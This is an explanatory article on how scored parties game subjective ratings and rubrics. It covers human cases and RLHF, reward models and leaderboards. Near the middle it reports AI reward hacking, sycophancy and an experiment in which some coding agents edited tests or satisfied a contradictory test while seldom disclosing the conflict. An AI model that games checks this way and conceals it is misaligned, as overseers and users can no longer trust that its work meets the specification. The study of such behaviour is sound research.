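# How subjective ratings and rubrics are gamed by those being scored, including when people judge AI outputs

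## Ratings, rubrics and the quality they stand for

A subjective rating is a score based on a person's judgement rather than on a count or a test with fixed answers. Supervisors rate employees, teachers grade essays, inspectors grade hospitals, and paid annotators and ordinary users now rate the outputs of AI models. Raters often work from a rubric, which is a written set of criteria, usually with weights. The scored party is whoever gains from a higher score, whether a worker, a student, a hospital, an AI model or the model's developer. Gaming means acting in ways that raise the score more than they raise the quality it stands for. Economists and social scientists were writing about the problem by the 1970s. AI developers now face it too, because they train models on human ratings and then use more ratings to decide which model is best.

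### Why organisations score by judgement

Organisations mostly rely on judgement when they cannot count what they want. The value of a scientist's work may take ten years to become clear, but a promotion committee has to decide sooner. A nurse's job has many sides, and the number of patients seen per shift measures only one of them. Sometimes nobody observes the outcome. A doctor who answers a stranger's question online, for example, seldom learns whether the stranger got better. A competent rater can consider the whole of the work, including circumstances that nobody thought to include in a formula, but the score then depends on what the rater notices and likes.

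A parent asked on HealthTap, an online service where physicians answer patients, when to worry about a three-month-old who had a cough but was feeding well and had no fever. The physician replied that a baby who feeds vigorously and stays active is probably fine, but that a baby who feeds less, or struggles to breathe after the parent has cleared its nose, needs an examination soon. The exchange comes from *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, for which Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) collected 150 such questions and had a language model answer them too.

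Suppose a health service wants to score answers like these and asks raters how "thorough", "clear" and "well supported" each one is. The intended quality is what the service cares about, which is that the answer is correct and sends the parent to a doctor when the baby needs one and not otherwise. Thoroughness, clarity and support are proxies for that quality, which a rater can assess by reading the answer. The score is the number the rater writes down. An answer can do well on the proxies but badly on the intended quality, and a rater can also misjudge the proxies.

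The service could ask for the score in several forms. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three, adapted from educational assessment. A holistic rating is one overall verdict, such as four out of five. An analytic rubric has the rater score each dimension separately. An atomic rubric breaks the dimensions into yes-or-no items, such as whether the answer mentions trouble breathing. In the notation of *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), the rubric for a prompt x is a set of criteria R(x) = {c₁, c₂, …, c_K}. Each criterion k has a weight w_k, and the weights sum to one. The usual total is the weighted sum w₁s₁ + … + w_K s_K, where s_k is the rater's score on criterion k.

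For example, suppose the parent gets two answers. One is short and correct. The other is long, lists many possible causes and cites references, but tells the parent that a baby without a fever never needs a doctor.

| Criterion | Weight | Short, correct answer | Long, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.4 | 3 | 5 |
| Clear | 0.3 | 5 | 4 |
| Well supported | 0.3 | 2 | 5 |
| Weighted score | | 3.3 | 4.7 |

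The rater has followed the rubric, and the dangerous answer has scored higher. The service could add a criterion for correctness, but a rater without medical training would have no good way to score it. A holistic rating would let the rater mark the long answer down for its one bad sentence, if the rater spotted it, but would leave no record of why either answer got its score.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, borrow a framework from political science that helps locate where this process went wrong. It separates four levels. The background concept is everything people might mean by a good medical answer. The systematised concept is the explicit definition somebody settles on. The instrument is the rubric, together with the instructions and the raters, and the measurements are the resulting scores. If a rubric leaves out correctness because the service never put it in its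 definition, the fault is conceptual, and better-trained raters won't fix it. If the definition includes correctness but the raters cannot recognise it, the fault is in the instrument. Wallach and colleagues want people to debate the definition openly before anyone builds an instrument, because otherwise the choice of what to value is hidden in scoring rules that outsiders find hard to read.

### Reliability and validity

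Reliability is the extent to which differences in scores reflect differences between the answers rather than between the raters. Validity is the extent to which the score tracks the intended quality. One form, criterion validity, is how well a score predicts the outcome people use it to predict, such as later job performance. The psychologist Donald Campbell, drawing on an older distinction from the study of perception, described unreliability as variable error, which changes from one reading to the next, and bias as constant error, which stays the same.

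A simple model shows why the two come apart. Let the score that rater j gives answer i be

s_ij = q_i + b_i + e_ij,

where q_i is the answer's true quality, b_i is an error that all raters share (a bonus for references, say) and e_ij is the rater's own noise. Reliability is then Var(q + b) / [Var(q + b) + Var(e)]. The shared error sits in the numerator, along with quality. Raters who all overvalue references in the same way will look reliable, and nothing in their agreement will reveal the mistake.

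Noise is the easier of the two errors to deal with, because averaging reduces it. Ratings of medical answers contain a lot of it. In *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?*, a study of AI answers to questions patients ask after spinal surgery, a single rater's reliability was 0.250 for accuracy, 0.324 for completeness and 0.211 for clarity, where 1 is perfect agreement. Averaging k raters turns a reliability of r into kr / [1 + (k − 1)r], so with three raters, reliability rises to 0.500 for accuracy and 0.445 for clarity. Those figures are still poor, but they keep improving as the service hires more raters, whereas the shared error b_i stays the same however many it hires.

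Supervisors do somewhat better. Earlier meta-analyses put the correlation between two supervisors' ratings of the same worker at about 0.52, but *Meta-Analysis of Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* describes a long dispute over that figure. Some critics think the figure reflects workplaces that encourage raters to disagree and to inflate their scores. If nearly everybody gets four out of five, the scores vary little, which can lower the correlation between two supervisors' ratings.

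Written criteria can push agreement much higher. In *Quality assessment of dry eye educational videos on Xiaohongshu*, the reliability between two raters was 0.974 on DISCERN, a checklist for the quality of health information, but 0.638 on a global quality score. The researchers coded false or misleading claims separately. That was sensible, because two people can agree almost perfectly that a video names its sources and discusses the alternatives without having settled whether its claims are true.

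Raters can also agree because they share a habit, such as scoring leniently. In nursing homes, independent raters using a scale that described each level of behaviour agreed significantly, but their scores bunched at the lenient end. *Rater Behavior as an Enactment Condition in Nursing Performance Appraisal* suggests that this agreement may reflect shared bias, in which case a reliable appraisal could still fail to tell good nurses from weak ones.

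The HealthTap experiment is the closest to the patient-answer example. Four physicians judged each of the 150 AI answers, and the researchers classed 56% as high in accuracy and 44% as low. Lay participants then read a mixture of doctors' answers and AI answers of both kinds. On average, they rated the low-accuracy answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' answers, and said they understood them better (4.56 against 4.32 on a five-point scale). The low-accuracy answers were if anything slightly shorter, so length does not explain these ratings. The low-accuracy group included answers that most of the physicians had marked only as "maybe" correct, so not every answer in it was plainly wrong, and the language model was an early one. The averages also don't show how far individual participants agreed. But an error that remains after averaging over about a hundred people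 is, in the terms of the model above, mostly b and not e.

Shekar and colleagues could detect the error because they could compare the ratings with physicians' verdicts, which were also judgements but better informed. Often no such reference is available. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* notes that the validity of image quality assessments is hard to establish without a reference standard, so researchers study reliability. Wallach and colleagues recommend collecting several kinds of evidence on validity, including whether scores predict later outcomes and what happens when people act on them. They also warn that evidence from one setting may not carry over to another.

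### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Putting a measure to a new use is one such change of setting. *Beyond Targets*, a commentary on waiting times in New Zealand's emergency departments, distinguishes measures from targets. The recorded time that patients wait is a measure, and a rule that they must leave within six hours is a target based on it. Three well-known sayings describe what happens to a measure after it becomes a target. People often treat them as the same saying, though they came from different fields and were about different things.

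In the early 1970s central banks began targeting the quantity of money in the economy, hoping to control inflation. Each country tended to choose the definition of money that had so far moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the definitions that the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year, the economist Charles Goodhart offered a "law" that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". In a later account, *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart calls it a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The original evidence is also open to doubt. Anyone who picks the relationship with the best past record should expect it to do a little worse afterwards, because part of a best record is luck.

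Goodhart's law can hold even when nobody cheats. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, imagines a government that notices that wedding ring sales predict births and restricts those sales to slow population growth. Couples marry without rings, or have children without marrying, and the correlation disappears.

*Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976), a paper on how to evaluate government programmes, proposes two "pessimistic laws". The first is that "the more any quantitative social indicator is used for social decision-making ...". The second is that heavier use also makes the indicator "more apt" to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". In one of the paper's examples, a teaching experiment in Texarkana, contractors whose fee depended on pupils' gains on a test taught them the answers to questions from it. Campbell thought achievement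 tests might be good indicators of learning so long as teachers were aiming at general competence, but poor ones once the scores became the goal.

Campbell expected the same problem with opinion surveys as with counts and tests. He predicted that if governments judged local services by surveying residents, political organisations would campaign to get the replies they wanted, and something like ballot-box stuffing would occur.

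Most people now quote Goodhart's law in the words of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" (as quoted in FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*). The sentence comes from a passage on examination performance in *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997), which is about the audit of British universities. It closely follows a line in Hoskin (1996), *The 'awful idea of accountability'*: "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure".

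All three are adages, and they don't specify how much pressure spoils a measure, how quickly, or how much information the measure still carries afterwards. Campbell described the evidence for the two laws as "predominantly anecdotal". He also named indicators that seemed fairly resistant, such as the American census and the cost-of-living index, and said researchers should study why. Taken literally, Strathern's version means that no exam is a good measure if anyone has a reason to pass it. The adages don't help estimate whether a given score will degrade, which depends on how hard it is for the people being scored to raise it by improving their work and how hard it is to raise it without doing so.

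### How human ratings enter AI development

Developers use human ratings to train AI models and to compare the finished products. The standard training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which starts with a language model that can already write fluent text. The model produces two answers to each of many prompts, and a rater picks the better one. Most people find choosing between two answers easier than scoring either one, and choosing avoids the problem that one rater may give a four to an answer that another would give a three.

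The developers then fit a reward model, a second model that learns to predict the raters' choices. It assigns each answer a single number r, usually on the assumption that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If two answers have equal rewards, each has a one-half chance of being chosen. If raters chose the long, wrong answer about the cough over the short, correct one three times in four, the best-fitting reward for the wrong answer would be higher by ln 3, or about 1.1 points. The reward model is fitted to predict raters' choices, so one that did this perfectly would reproduce their shared errors as well as their good judgments.

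In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers commonly subtract a penalty from the score to limit how far the language model drifts from its starting version. Raters never read most of these answers. The reward model is a proxy for their judgement, which is itself a proxy for correctness.

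A single number also gives developers little idea of why an answer did well, and Chen and colleagues think this is one reason rubrics spread through the field. Up to 2023, they say, developers used rubrics mainly to evaluate models. Developers then began to use them in training as well, for open-ended tasks where no program can check the answer. The rater for these tasks is often a judge model, an AI model that scores another model's output against the written criteria.

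Finished models go through a similar comparison. A public leaderboard shows a visitor two answers from unnamed models, records which one the visitor prefers, and typically fits the same kind of formula, with one number per model instead of one per answer. Developers advertise their rankings, and customers consult them. A visitor who prefers the long answer about the baby's cough helps move the model that wrote it up the ranking, even if the visitor could not have known that the advice was wrong.

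## What counts as gaming

The leaderboard visitor who preferred the long, wrong answer about the baby's cough made a mistake that helped the model that wrote it, but that alone doesn't show whether anyone gamed the leaderboard. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision*, define gaming as exploiting an incentive scheme out of self-interest, in a way that harms the designer's aims. People can do this by diverting effort to whatever the scheme measures, exploiting its classification rules, or timing their decisions for when the reward is highest.

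### Three forms of gaming

Ederer and colleagues cite a study of university teaching as an example of diverted effort. *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) used the random assignment of students to professors, which rules out better students choosing certain teachers. Professors who were good at raising results in the current course taught in ways that improved their student evaluations, which are subjective ratings, but their students did worse in more advanced courses.

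Classification rules matter most when the score is a ratio. In 2004 the UK's National Health Service began paying general practices partly according to the share of eligible patients who received appropriate care. A practice could exclude patients for whom the care was unsuitable, such as the terminally ill. Gravelle, Sutton and Ma (2008), in *Doctor Behaviour under a Pay for Performance Contract*, write the measure as N/(P − E), where N is the number of patients for whom the practice met the standard, P is the number it reports as having the disease, and E is the number it excludes. If a practice has 100 heart patients and controls the blood pressure of 63, its score is 63%, below the 70% needed for full payment. Excluding ten of the other 37 raises the score to 63/90, or 70%, without changing any patient's blood pressure.

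Among 916 Scottish practices, those that missed full payment in the first year excluded more patients in the second year than those with nothing left to gain. The paper's abstract gives the suspicious exclusions as 0.87% of patients in the first group, while its introduction implies 1.3%. Both figures are small, and most practices treated more patients than full payment required.

Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, studied how salespeople at a large software company timed deals under an accelerating commission scheme, in which further sales earn a higher rate. They accepted much lower prices in quarters when closing a deal paid them more, and the mispricing cost the company 6–8% of revenue. An employee can similarly game a subjective rating by saving visible successes for the weeks before the annual review.

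### Gaming and improvement

Ederer and colleagues' definition depends on what the designer wanted, which may differ from what everyone else takes the score to mean. *Strategic Evaluation* (Laufer, Levy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of grade inflation. Across 200 American colleges, A's rose from 15% of letter grades in 1960 to 43% in 2009. Students like high grades, and colleges gain from employable graduates and generous alumni, so an inflated grade need not harm the college that awarded it. But it does harm employers who rely on grades to find out who did well. Gaming is therefore better judged against the quality the score is meant to measure.

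In the earlier model of a score, s = q + b + e, q is true quality, b is the error that raters share and e is noise. People being scored can raise s through q, b or both. In *The Algorithm Game*, Bambauer and Zarsky (2018) imagine a scheme that estimates people's health from their food purchases and activity trackers. People can raise q by exercising and eating well, or raise only b by buying carrots they don't eat and strapping the tracker to their dog. Bambauer and Zarsky still call a response gaming if it improves health a little, as long as that improvement is trivial compared with the rise in the score.

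Many cases are mixed in this way. In an example from ASCD's *Teaching to the Test*, a vocabulary test samples 25 words from a list of 500, and a teacher who has obtained a copy drills the class on those 25. Suppose a student already knew half the list, and so about half the tested words. After the drill, the student scores 100% instead of about 50%, but has learned only 12 or 13 new words, which raises their knowledge of the list from 50% to about 52.5%. Only about 2.5 points of the 50-point rise in the score reflect real improvement.

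*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) classifies a scoring scheme as encouraging improvement if people's average true quality is higher after they respond to it than before, and as encouraging gaming otherwise. By that rule, a scheme that raised scores enormously and quality very slightly would count as encouraging improvement, so the size of the two changes matters too. In the paper's example, a software company favours applicants who contribute to open-source projects. Applicants who respond by contributing more will improve if contributing makes people better engineers. But if good engineers merely happen to contribute more, the extra contributions will raise scores without raising skill. The company's records could show the same correlation in both cases, so the company cannot tell improvement from gaming without knowing whether contributing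 improves skill.

### Self-presentation, faking and fraud

Gaming is action by the scored party that raises the score more than the intended quality and leaves the score overstating that quality. The second condition excludes cases that don't seem like gaming, such as an applicant who describes real achievements clearly. The description raises the interviewer's rating without making the applicant any better at the job. But an interviewer who hasn't heard about the achievements underrates the applicant, so b is negative, and a clear account brings it back towards zero.

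Psychologists call people's attempts to shape how others see them "impression management", whether or not the attempts are honest. Levashina and Campion (2007), in *Measuring Faking in the Employment Interview*, reserve "faking" for the deceptive kind, in which candidates consciously distort their answers to get a better score or make a better impression. Their questionnaire ranges from mild items, such as exaggerating one's responsibilities in a previous job, to claiming skills one does not have. They found that over 90% of undergraduate job candidates faked in interviews, and that between 28% and 75% did things closer to lying. The first figure covers a very broad category, which includes even a candidate who left a job partly because of a quarrel with the boss and mentions only the lack of promotion.

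Faking depends on whether what someone says is honest, while gaming depends on the effect on the score, so either can occur without the other. A candidate whose lie doesn't fool the interviewer has faked without gaming the interview. A professor can game student evaluations without saying anything false by preparing students only for this term's exam. Fraud is illegal deception for gain, and it counts as gaming when it works. Bambauer and Zarsky's examples include the software in some Volkswagen cars that reported false emissions during inspections.

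### Rater error and surrogation

Scores can also be too high when the scored party has done nothing to raise them. A lenient rater marks everyone up. A halo effect occurs when one favourable impression, such as an employee's confidence, spills over into the rater's view of unrelated qualities. These are rater errors, and they become gaming only when somebody acts on them, for instance an employee who has noticed what confidence does for ratings and rehearses presentations instead of checking the figures in them. (Economists call effort spent on pleasing or persuading a rater influence activity, and some of it is productive.)

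Laufer and colleagues cite evidence that instructors who give high grades receive better evaluations from their students. An instructor who gives undeserved A's to get good evaluations is gaming those evaluations, but the students' grades are wrong because the rater was lenient, not because the students gamed them.

Surrogation is harder to separate from gaming. The term comes from management accounting research and describes people who begin to treat a measure as if it were the thing it measures. A manager whose job is to make customers more satisfied may come to believe that the survey score is customer satisfaction. In experiments, managers have done this even when their pay did not depend on the measure. Unlike a manager who games the survey, one who surrogates doesn't realize that the score no longer reflects satisfaction. But both might pester customers for top marks, with the same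 effect on the score.

### Does gaming need intent?

Bambauer and Zarsky think gaming requires intent. They exclude accidents and confusion but don't require malice; "a knowing attempt" to change how the proxy is measured is enough. Someone who puts the tracker on the dog is therefore gaming, unlike someone whose dog runs off with it. The surrogating manager is a borderline case, because the manager means to raise the survey score but sees no other goal.

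A purely functional definition depends only on what the action did to the score and the quality, not on what the scored party knew or wanted. This is practical because an employer reading the survey scores is equally misled whatever the manager believed. Intent is also hard to observe, which is why Levashina and Campion used anonymous questionnaires rather than watching interviews.

The functional definition also covers adaptation that nobody planned. If raters overvalue references, RLHF can produce a model that adds them whether or not they support anything, and an observer can establish this without deciding whether the model has intentions. AI researchers generally define the problem by the designer's intentions rather than the model's. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes reward hacking as an effective but unintended way of obtaining reward. *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation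 of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) repeats a widely used definition of "specification gaming" as behaviour that meets the literal specification without achieving the intended outcome. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) separates exploits that a model learns in training from similar behaviour once people are using it. It places sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy, in the second group.

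An experiment with coding agents shows how hard it is to determine intent even when researchers can read a model's reasoning. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave five models 20 small programming tasks, each with a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. One task asked for a function that recognises palindromes while ignoring punctuation, but a test required it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". Ozer and Nti told the agents to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but also that a task was accepted when all tests passed. They counted it as cheating if an agent edited the tests or wrote code that satisfied the contradictory one.

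Two Claude models never cheated, while GPT-5.6, Qwen and DeepSeek cheated in 86%, 69% and 65% of attempts. These three recognised the conflict between the specification and the tests in their reasoning 95% of the time, but clearly disclosed it only 27% of the time. This looks like knowing misconduct, but when Ozer and Nti added one sentence saying that the specification took priority over the tests, there was no cheating in 280 further attempts, which included two more models. Perhaps the models had thought the user most wanted the tests to pass, which would make their motive less clear but would not excuse their failure to mention the conflict. Ozer and Nti avoid the question of motive by measuring behaviour and making no claim about inner experience.

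The main objection to the functional definition is that "gaming" implies blame. Bambauer and Zarsky try to use the word neutrally, as game theorists do, but expect people to call the same behaviour cheating in the poor and shrewdness in the rich. Miller and colleagues accept that the label often carries a moral judgement, usually that of whoever runs the system. The Society for Cultural Anthropology's *Shady Cultures* describes consultants who help websites rank higher in search results and have to guess how much is allowed, because search companies penalise sites they think have gone too far. Calling an AI model's behaviour gaming also risks blaming the model instead of the developer who chose what to reward.

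These are good reasons to separate the claim that a score is no longer trustworthy from the claim that somebody cheated. Judging the score requires knowing only how the behaviour affected the score and the quality of the work, but an accusation of cheating requires evidence of what the person knew.

### Hard cases

A student learns that the essay rubric gives marks for a counterargument and adds one to every essay. At first it is a stock paragraph, but after some months the student starts looking for objections before writing, and the essays improve. The student wanted marks throughout, but under the functional definition, the early gains are gaming and the later ones are improvement. A teacher could check whether the writing has improved by setting a new task and scoring it on other criteria. Experiments that disclose a rubric to only some students allow a similar comparison. If the school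 has no idea of good writing apart from the rubric, the definition can't separate gaming from improvement, because there is no other standard against which the score could be too high.

Drilling for a test is harmless if the test covers everything that matters. A class that drills every product up to 12 × 12 for a test on all of them has learned its times tables. The Wilson Quarterly's *Teach to the Test?* argues that if educators design the curriculum carefully and the test follows it, teaching to the test means teaching what students ought to learn. But most tests cover only a sample of what students should learn. Education Week (2008) points out that scores on a well-aimed test still inflate if teachers neglect untested material that the scores are supposed to reflect, and that some of the worst inflation on record occurred in Kentucky's standards-based programme. A second test with different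 questions on the same curriculum would show how much of the gain was real.

Whether something counts as gaming can also depend on whose score is being considered. Brookings' *The costs of misusing test-based accountability in schools* mentions schools that give priority to "bubble students", those close to the pass mark. These pupils may really learn more, but the school's pass rate rises by more than its pupils' average learning. The school's score is therefore gamed even if those pupils' own scores improved honestly.

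Laufer and colleagues give the example of hiring for culture fit. Some American law schools offer golf lessons, partly because elite firms like to hire people who can talk about golf. An able graduate from a poor family might take the lessons and get a job at one of these firms. If the interview score stands for ability as a lawyer, the lessons weren't gaming, because they made the score more accurate by preventing the firm from underrating the graduate. If the score stands for a privileged background, which is what the firm is really looking for in this example, the lessons were gaming. The definition doesn't settle which reading is right, and most people would say that the firm is at fault. Oddly, the definition also implies that an applicant who falsely claims to love golf isn't gaming a score for legal ability if the lie only cancels an unfair penalty, though the applicant is faking by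 Levashina and Campion's standard.

Finally, an AI model might add headings to its answers. Some readers find what they need faster, while others get no practical help but think the answer looks more professional. Miller and colleagues' approach suggests testing this by showing people the same text with and without headings, then measuring both their ratings and how well they can use the answer. If ratings rise among readers who get no benefit, that part of the gain is gaming, even though the headings help everyone else. Whether the model's overall gain counts as gaming depends on how many readers of each kind there are and how much weight the developer gives each, which the definition leaves open.

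## Vague criteria and criteria that cannot be checked

A health service whose raters preferred the long, wrong answer about the baby's cough would probably start by rewriting the rubric. That helps only if the wording was too loose for raters to tell what earns a point. A criterion may instead be clear but describe something the rater has no way to observe, or something that takes an hour to check when the rater has only three minutes. People complain about "vague criteria" in all three cases.

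### How each defect invites gaming

Suppose the service adds the criterion "insightful". Each rater has to decide what that means, and one may look for an unusual diagnosis while another looks for sympathy with a worried parent. A writer can score well without knowing which the rater wants, because mentioning a rare disease or using a technical term will impress most people. Adding either takes seconds and doesn't require knowing when a baby needs a doctor.

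"Every factual claim is true" is a much clearer criterion. But if an answer states that 98% of coughs at this age clear up within a week, a rater who has no medical training and sees only the answer can't tell whether the figure is right. A writer can easily game this criterion by inventing precise facts. A careful writer who says only that most coughs clear up on their own may score lower. Extra reading time wouldn't help, since the evidence isn't in the text. The service would have to find a rater who already knows the subject, or let the rater consult other sources.

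Once the rater can consult other sources, the obstacle becomes time. Checking ten references might take an hour, so a rater with three minutes will probably just count them, and a writer can add references much faster than anyone can read them. Spot checks help a little. If three of the ten references are invented and the rater opens two at random, the chance of catching at least one is 53%. That would worry a writer if the penalty were the whole score rather than a single mark.

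### Whether precise wording helps

The natural remedy for a vague criterion like "insightful" is to replace it with items that any two raters would score alike. There is a simple argument that this makes gaming easier, though each of its steps is only partly right. The argument is that precise criteria reduce disagreement between raters but can also be listed, so a writer who sees or guesses the list can include those items without the writing being insightful.

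In ASCD's *What's Wrong—and What's Right—with Rubrics* (1997), James Popham, an American specialist in educational testing, accepts that the long, detailed scoring rules written for early high-stakes exam rubrics generally make raters more likely to agree. But the rules can only have this effect if raters use them. In *Mark my words* (2011), Bloxham, Boyd and Orr asked 12 lecturers at two universities to think aloud while grading two assignments. The lecturers judged each piece as a whole. Many ignored the written criteria, and those who consulted them mostly did so afterwards, to refine, check or justify a grade. The study is small, but it suggests that a rubric can appear to explain a grade that the marker reached in some other way.

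Some vagueness also remains after a criterion is rewritten. "Insightful" could become "makes a relevant point that most parents would not know", which is better, but raters can still disagree about what is relevant and what most parents know. One philosophical theory holds that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can locate. 3:16am's *Lonely on the fruitful fusion of Williamson's, Sorensen's and Fine's theories* says that, on this theory, finer criteria may reduce ambiguity and noise but can't remove our ignorance of where the boundaries are.

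The designers of England's National Vocational Qualifications wanted standards so clear that every assessor would apply them the same way. In *Competence-Based Assessment* (1995), the British education researcher Alison Wolf describes the spiral of specification that followed. Assessors read the original criteria differently, so officials added statements about the range of situations each one covered, and later added guidance on what counted as evidence. Every addition contained new words to interpret. Universities have accumulated similar paperwork since the 1990s, and Bloxham's *Conceptual Acrobatics* quotes a list that includes rubrics, marking guides, grade descriptors and benchmark statements.

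A longer list might still leave out much of what makes work good. Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, argues that splitting a judgement into preset criteria doesn't fully capture how markers weigh many qualities together, and can distort the grade. For example, a marker may think an essay is the best in the class, then find that its criterion scores add up to a B. Perhaps the essay makes its argument through humour, which nobody thought to list. The marker must then either raise the scores until they add up to an A or award a grade that seems wrong.

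The marker's overall impression could be the mistaken one, because charm, among other things, can distort holistic ratings. A gap between the list and the overall judgement shows that at least one of them is wrong, but finding out which requires other evidence, such as the student's later work. In *Social moderation and calibration versus codification*, O'Donovan, Sadler and Reimann find that attempts to write down academic standards and apply them consistently have not succeeded, and they consider calibration, in which markers bring their judgements into line with one another, as a way forward. Calibration should reduce noise, though markers could also learn one another's biases.

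The weakest step in the argument is the claim that a writer can supply any listed item without the quality, since some items require it. For the patient answer, "cites at least three sources" and "correctly names the breathing problems that mean a baby needs a doctor today" are both precise items. A writer can satisfy the first by inventing three sources, but can satisfy the second only by telling the parent what the parent needs to know. Scoring the second item takes a rater who knows the signs.

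Popham defends rubrics that have three to five criteria, each covering a key part of the skill that a teacher can teach and a student can use again on other tasks. Organisation is a good criterion for essays because a student who learns to organise one essay can organise the next. Popham criticises a science task in which students look at a picture of a vacuum bottle and identify the materials that people had to invent before they could make it. Its criteria apply only to that picture, so they make scoring quick and consistent, but students learn very little from them. Rubrics at the other extreme define the top level as "a superior response", which gives students no guidance.

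Popham would give up some agreement between scorers when it conflicts with usefulness for teaching. That is sensible in a classroom, where a teacher reads the same students' work all year and can correct a bad grade later. It is harder to accept in a national exam, where a student's university place may depend on who scored the paper.

### Rules and standards in law

Lawmakers make a similar choice between rules and standards. A rule, such as a 30 mph speed limit, defines violations in advance. Under a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, a court decides afterwards what was reasonable. Ederer and colleagues cite legal scholars who think standards are harder to game. David Weisbach argued in 2000 that vagueness can reduce the gaming of tax rules. In 2006 Robert Scott and George Triantis argued that vague contract terms can give the parties better reasons to fulfil the contract's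 spirit instead of its narrow stipulations. A tax adviser can test a scheme against a rule before anyone uses it, but under a standard the adviser has to guess how a judge will view the scheme's purpose.

Honest taxpayers also have to guess. Some will pay for advice they shouldn't need, and others will avoid transactions that a court would have allowed. In Ederer and colleagues' model of employment, workers who dislike risk need higher pay to accept uncertainty about how their employer will reward them, so an employer is sometimes better off tolerating some gaming.

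"Gives the parent sound advice" is a standard in this sense, and "mentions trouble breathing" is a rule. But a judge applying a standard usually has legal training, hears from both sides, and gives reasons that the loser can appeal. None of this is true of a lay rater with three minutes. With such a rater, a writer may be able to satisfy a vague standard without meeting its intent, because the writer only has to predict what will impress a hurried reader.

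### The SAT essay

The SAT is an admissions test used by many American colleges. In March 2005 the College Board, the nonprofit organisation that runs it, added a 25-minute essay on a broad question, such as whether success requires failure. The College Board researchers Kobrin, Deng and Shaw describe the scoring in *Does Quantity Equal Quality?* Two trained readers each gave the essay one holistic score from 1 to 6, based on its reasoning, organisation, evidence and language, among other things. Their scores added up to a total from 2 to 12, and an expert reader stepped in if they differed by more than a point. The essay made up about a quarter of the writing score, and multiple-choice questions made up the rest.

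Les Perelman, a director of undergraduate writing at MIT, suspected that longer SAT essays scored higher regardless of content. *SAT Essay Test Rewards Length and Ignores Errors* (Winerip, 2005) reports that after a College Board representative disagreed, Perelman counted the words in 15 graded samples from a booklet for schools, 23 from the College Board's website and 16 used to train readers. The shortest essays, typically 100 words, got a 1, and the longest, about 400 words, got a 6. Perelman said that someone who graded by length alone would be right over 90% of the time.

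College Board officials replied that the relationship was real but weaker than that. They said readers also rewarded good short essays, and that the organisation had been wrong not to publish any. Samples that illustrate each grade may well be unusually clear cases, which would make them a poor guide to ordinary essays. Kobrin and colleagues later examined 2,820 real essays from the first three sittings and found a correlation of 0.62 between word count and score, with word count alone explaining 39% of the variation in scores. On the study's figures, an extra 100 words went with about 1.3 more points out of 12. Still, one essay of 220 words scored 11, and one of 329 words got full marks.

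This was a much weaker link than Perelman had described, but a strong one for something as easy to add as length. It doesn't prove that padding worked, because good writers may write more in 25 minutes and developing an argument takes space. Kobrin and colleagues proposed a better test, in which readers would score essays that had the same topic and examples but differed in length. One student told Salon (2005) that she and her friends had heard about Perelman's finding on the way to the May test, "so we all tried to write as much as possible".

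The College Board's guide told readers that they were scoring "the writing, and not the correctness of facts", and gave the example of a student who dates the start of the American Revolution to 1842. Winerip describes a top-scoring sample in which the Civil War begins with two shots at Fort Sumter in late 1862. The bombardment took place in early 1861 and involved about 4,000 shots. Readers were supposed to read each essay once, in two to three minutes, so they could hardly have checked its history. Officials instead justified the policy by saying that anxious students write badly and that a forgotten date shouldn't stop anyone from finishing.

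The policy is defensible if the score represents only the ability to write clear prose under pressure. But a college might reasonably have thought it represented other abilities too, such as supporting an argument with evidence, and the policy let invented evidence count as much as real evidence, though it was quicker to produce. Perelman told Malady, in *The SAT writing test teaches students how not to write*, that "trying to be true will hold you back". He had heard of students inventing the deaths of living parents, which even a well-informed reader could not have detected.

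People training to score SAT essays had to pass a test themselves. Karin Klein, a newspaper editorial writer who took it, describes it in the Los Angeles Times' *How I Gamed the SAT*. Candidates scored three sets of ten essays, and on at least one set they had to match the official grade exactly on half the essays and come within a point on 90%. Klein found weak essays easy to grade but struggled to separate a 4 from a 5 or a 6. When an essay deserved at least a 4 and might be a 5, Klein gave it a 5, which would be within a point of the official grade even if that was a 6, and passed all three sets. A reader who did the same in live scoring would have agreed closely with colleagues without being able to tell a good essay from an excellent one.

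Perelman also tried coaching. WORLD's *Writes of passage* reports that an 18-year-old student scored 5 out of 6 with an essay that blamed the New Deal on economic competition with Russia. Perelman later coached 16 students who were about to retake the test after mediocre essay scores. *The Story Behind the SAT Overhaul* (Balf, 2014) says he told them to include plenty of detail, true or not, to use words like "plethora" and "myriad", and to insert two or three quotations chosen in advance, relevant or not. By Perelman's account, 15 of the 16 then scored above the 90th percentile.

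There was apparently no comparison group, and the figures are Perelman's own. Students who retake a test after a poor result also tend to improve without help, partly because they are unlikely to be as unlucky twice. But luck can't easily explain this result. Even if each student had a 50% chance of passing the 90th percentile without coaching, the chance of at least 15 of the 16 doing so would be only about 1 in 3,900. If the account is accurate, the coaching probably worked. It might have taught the students something useful about organising an essay, but Perelman didn't think it had made them better writers, and told them never to write that way again.

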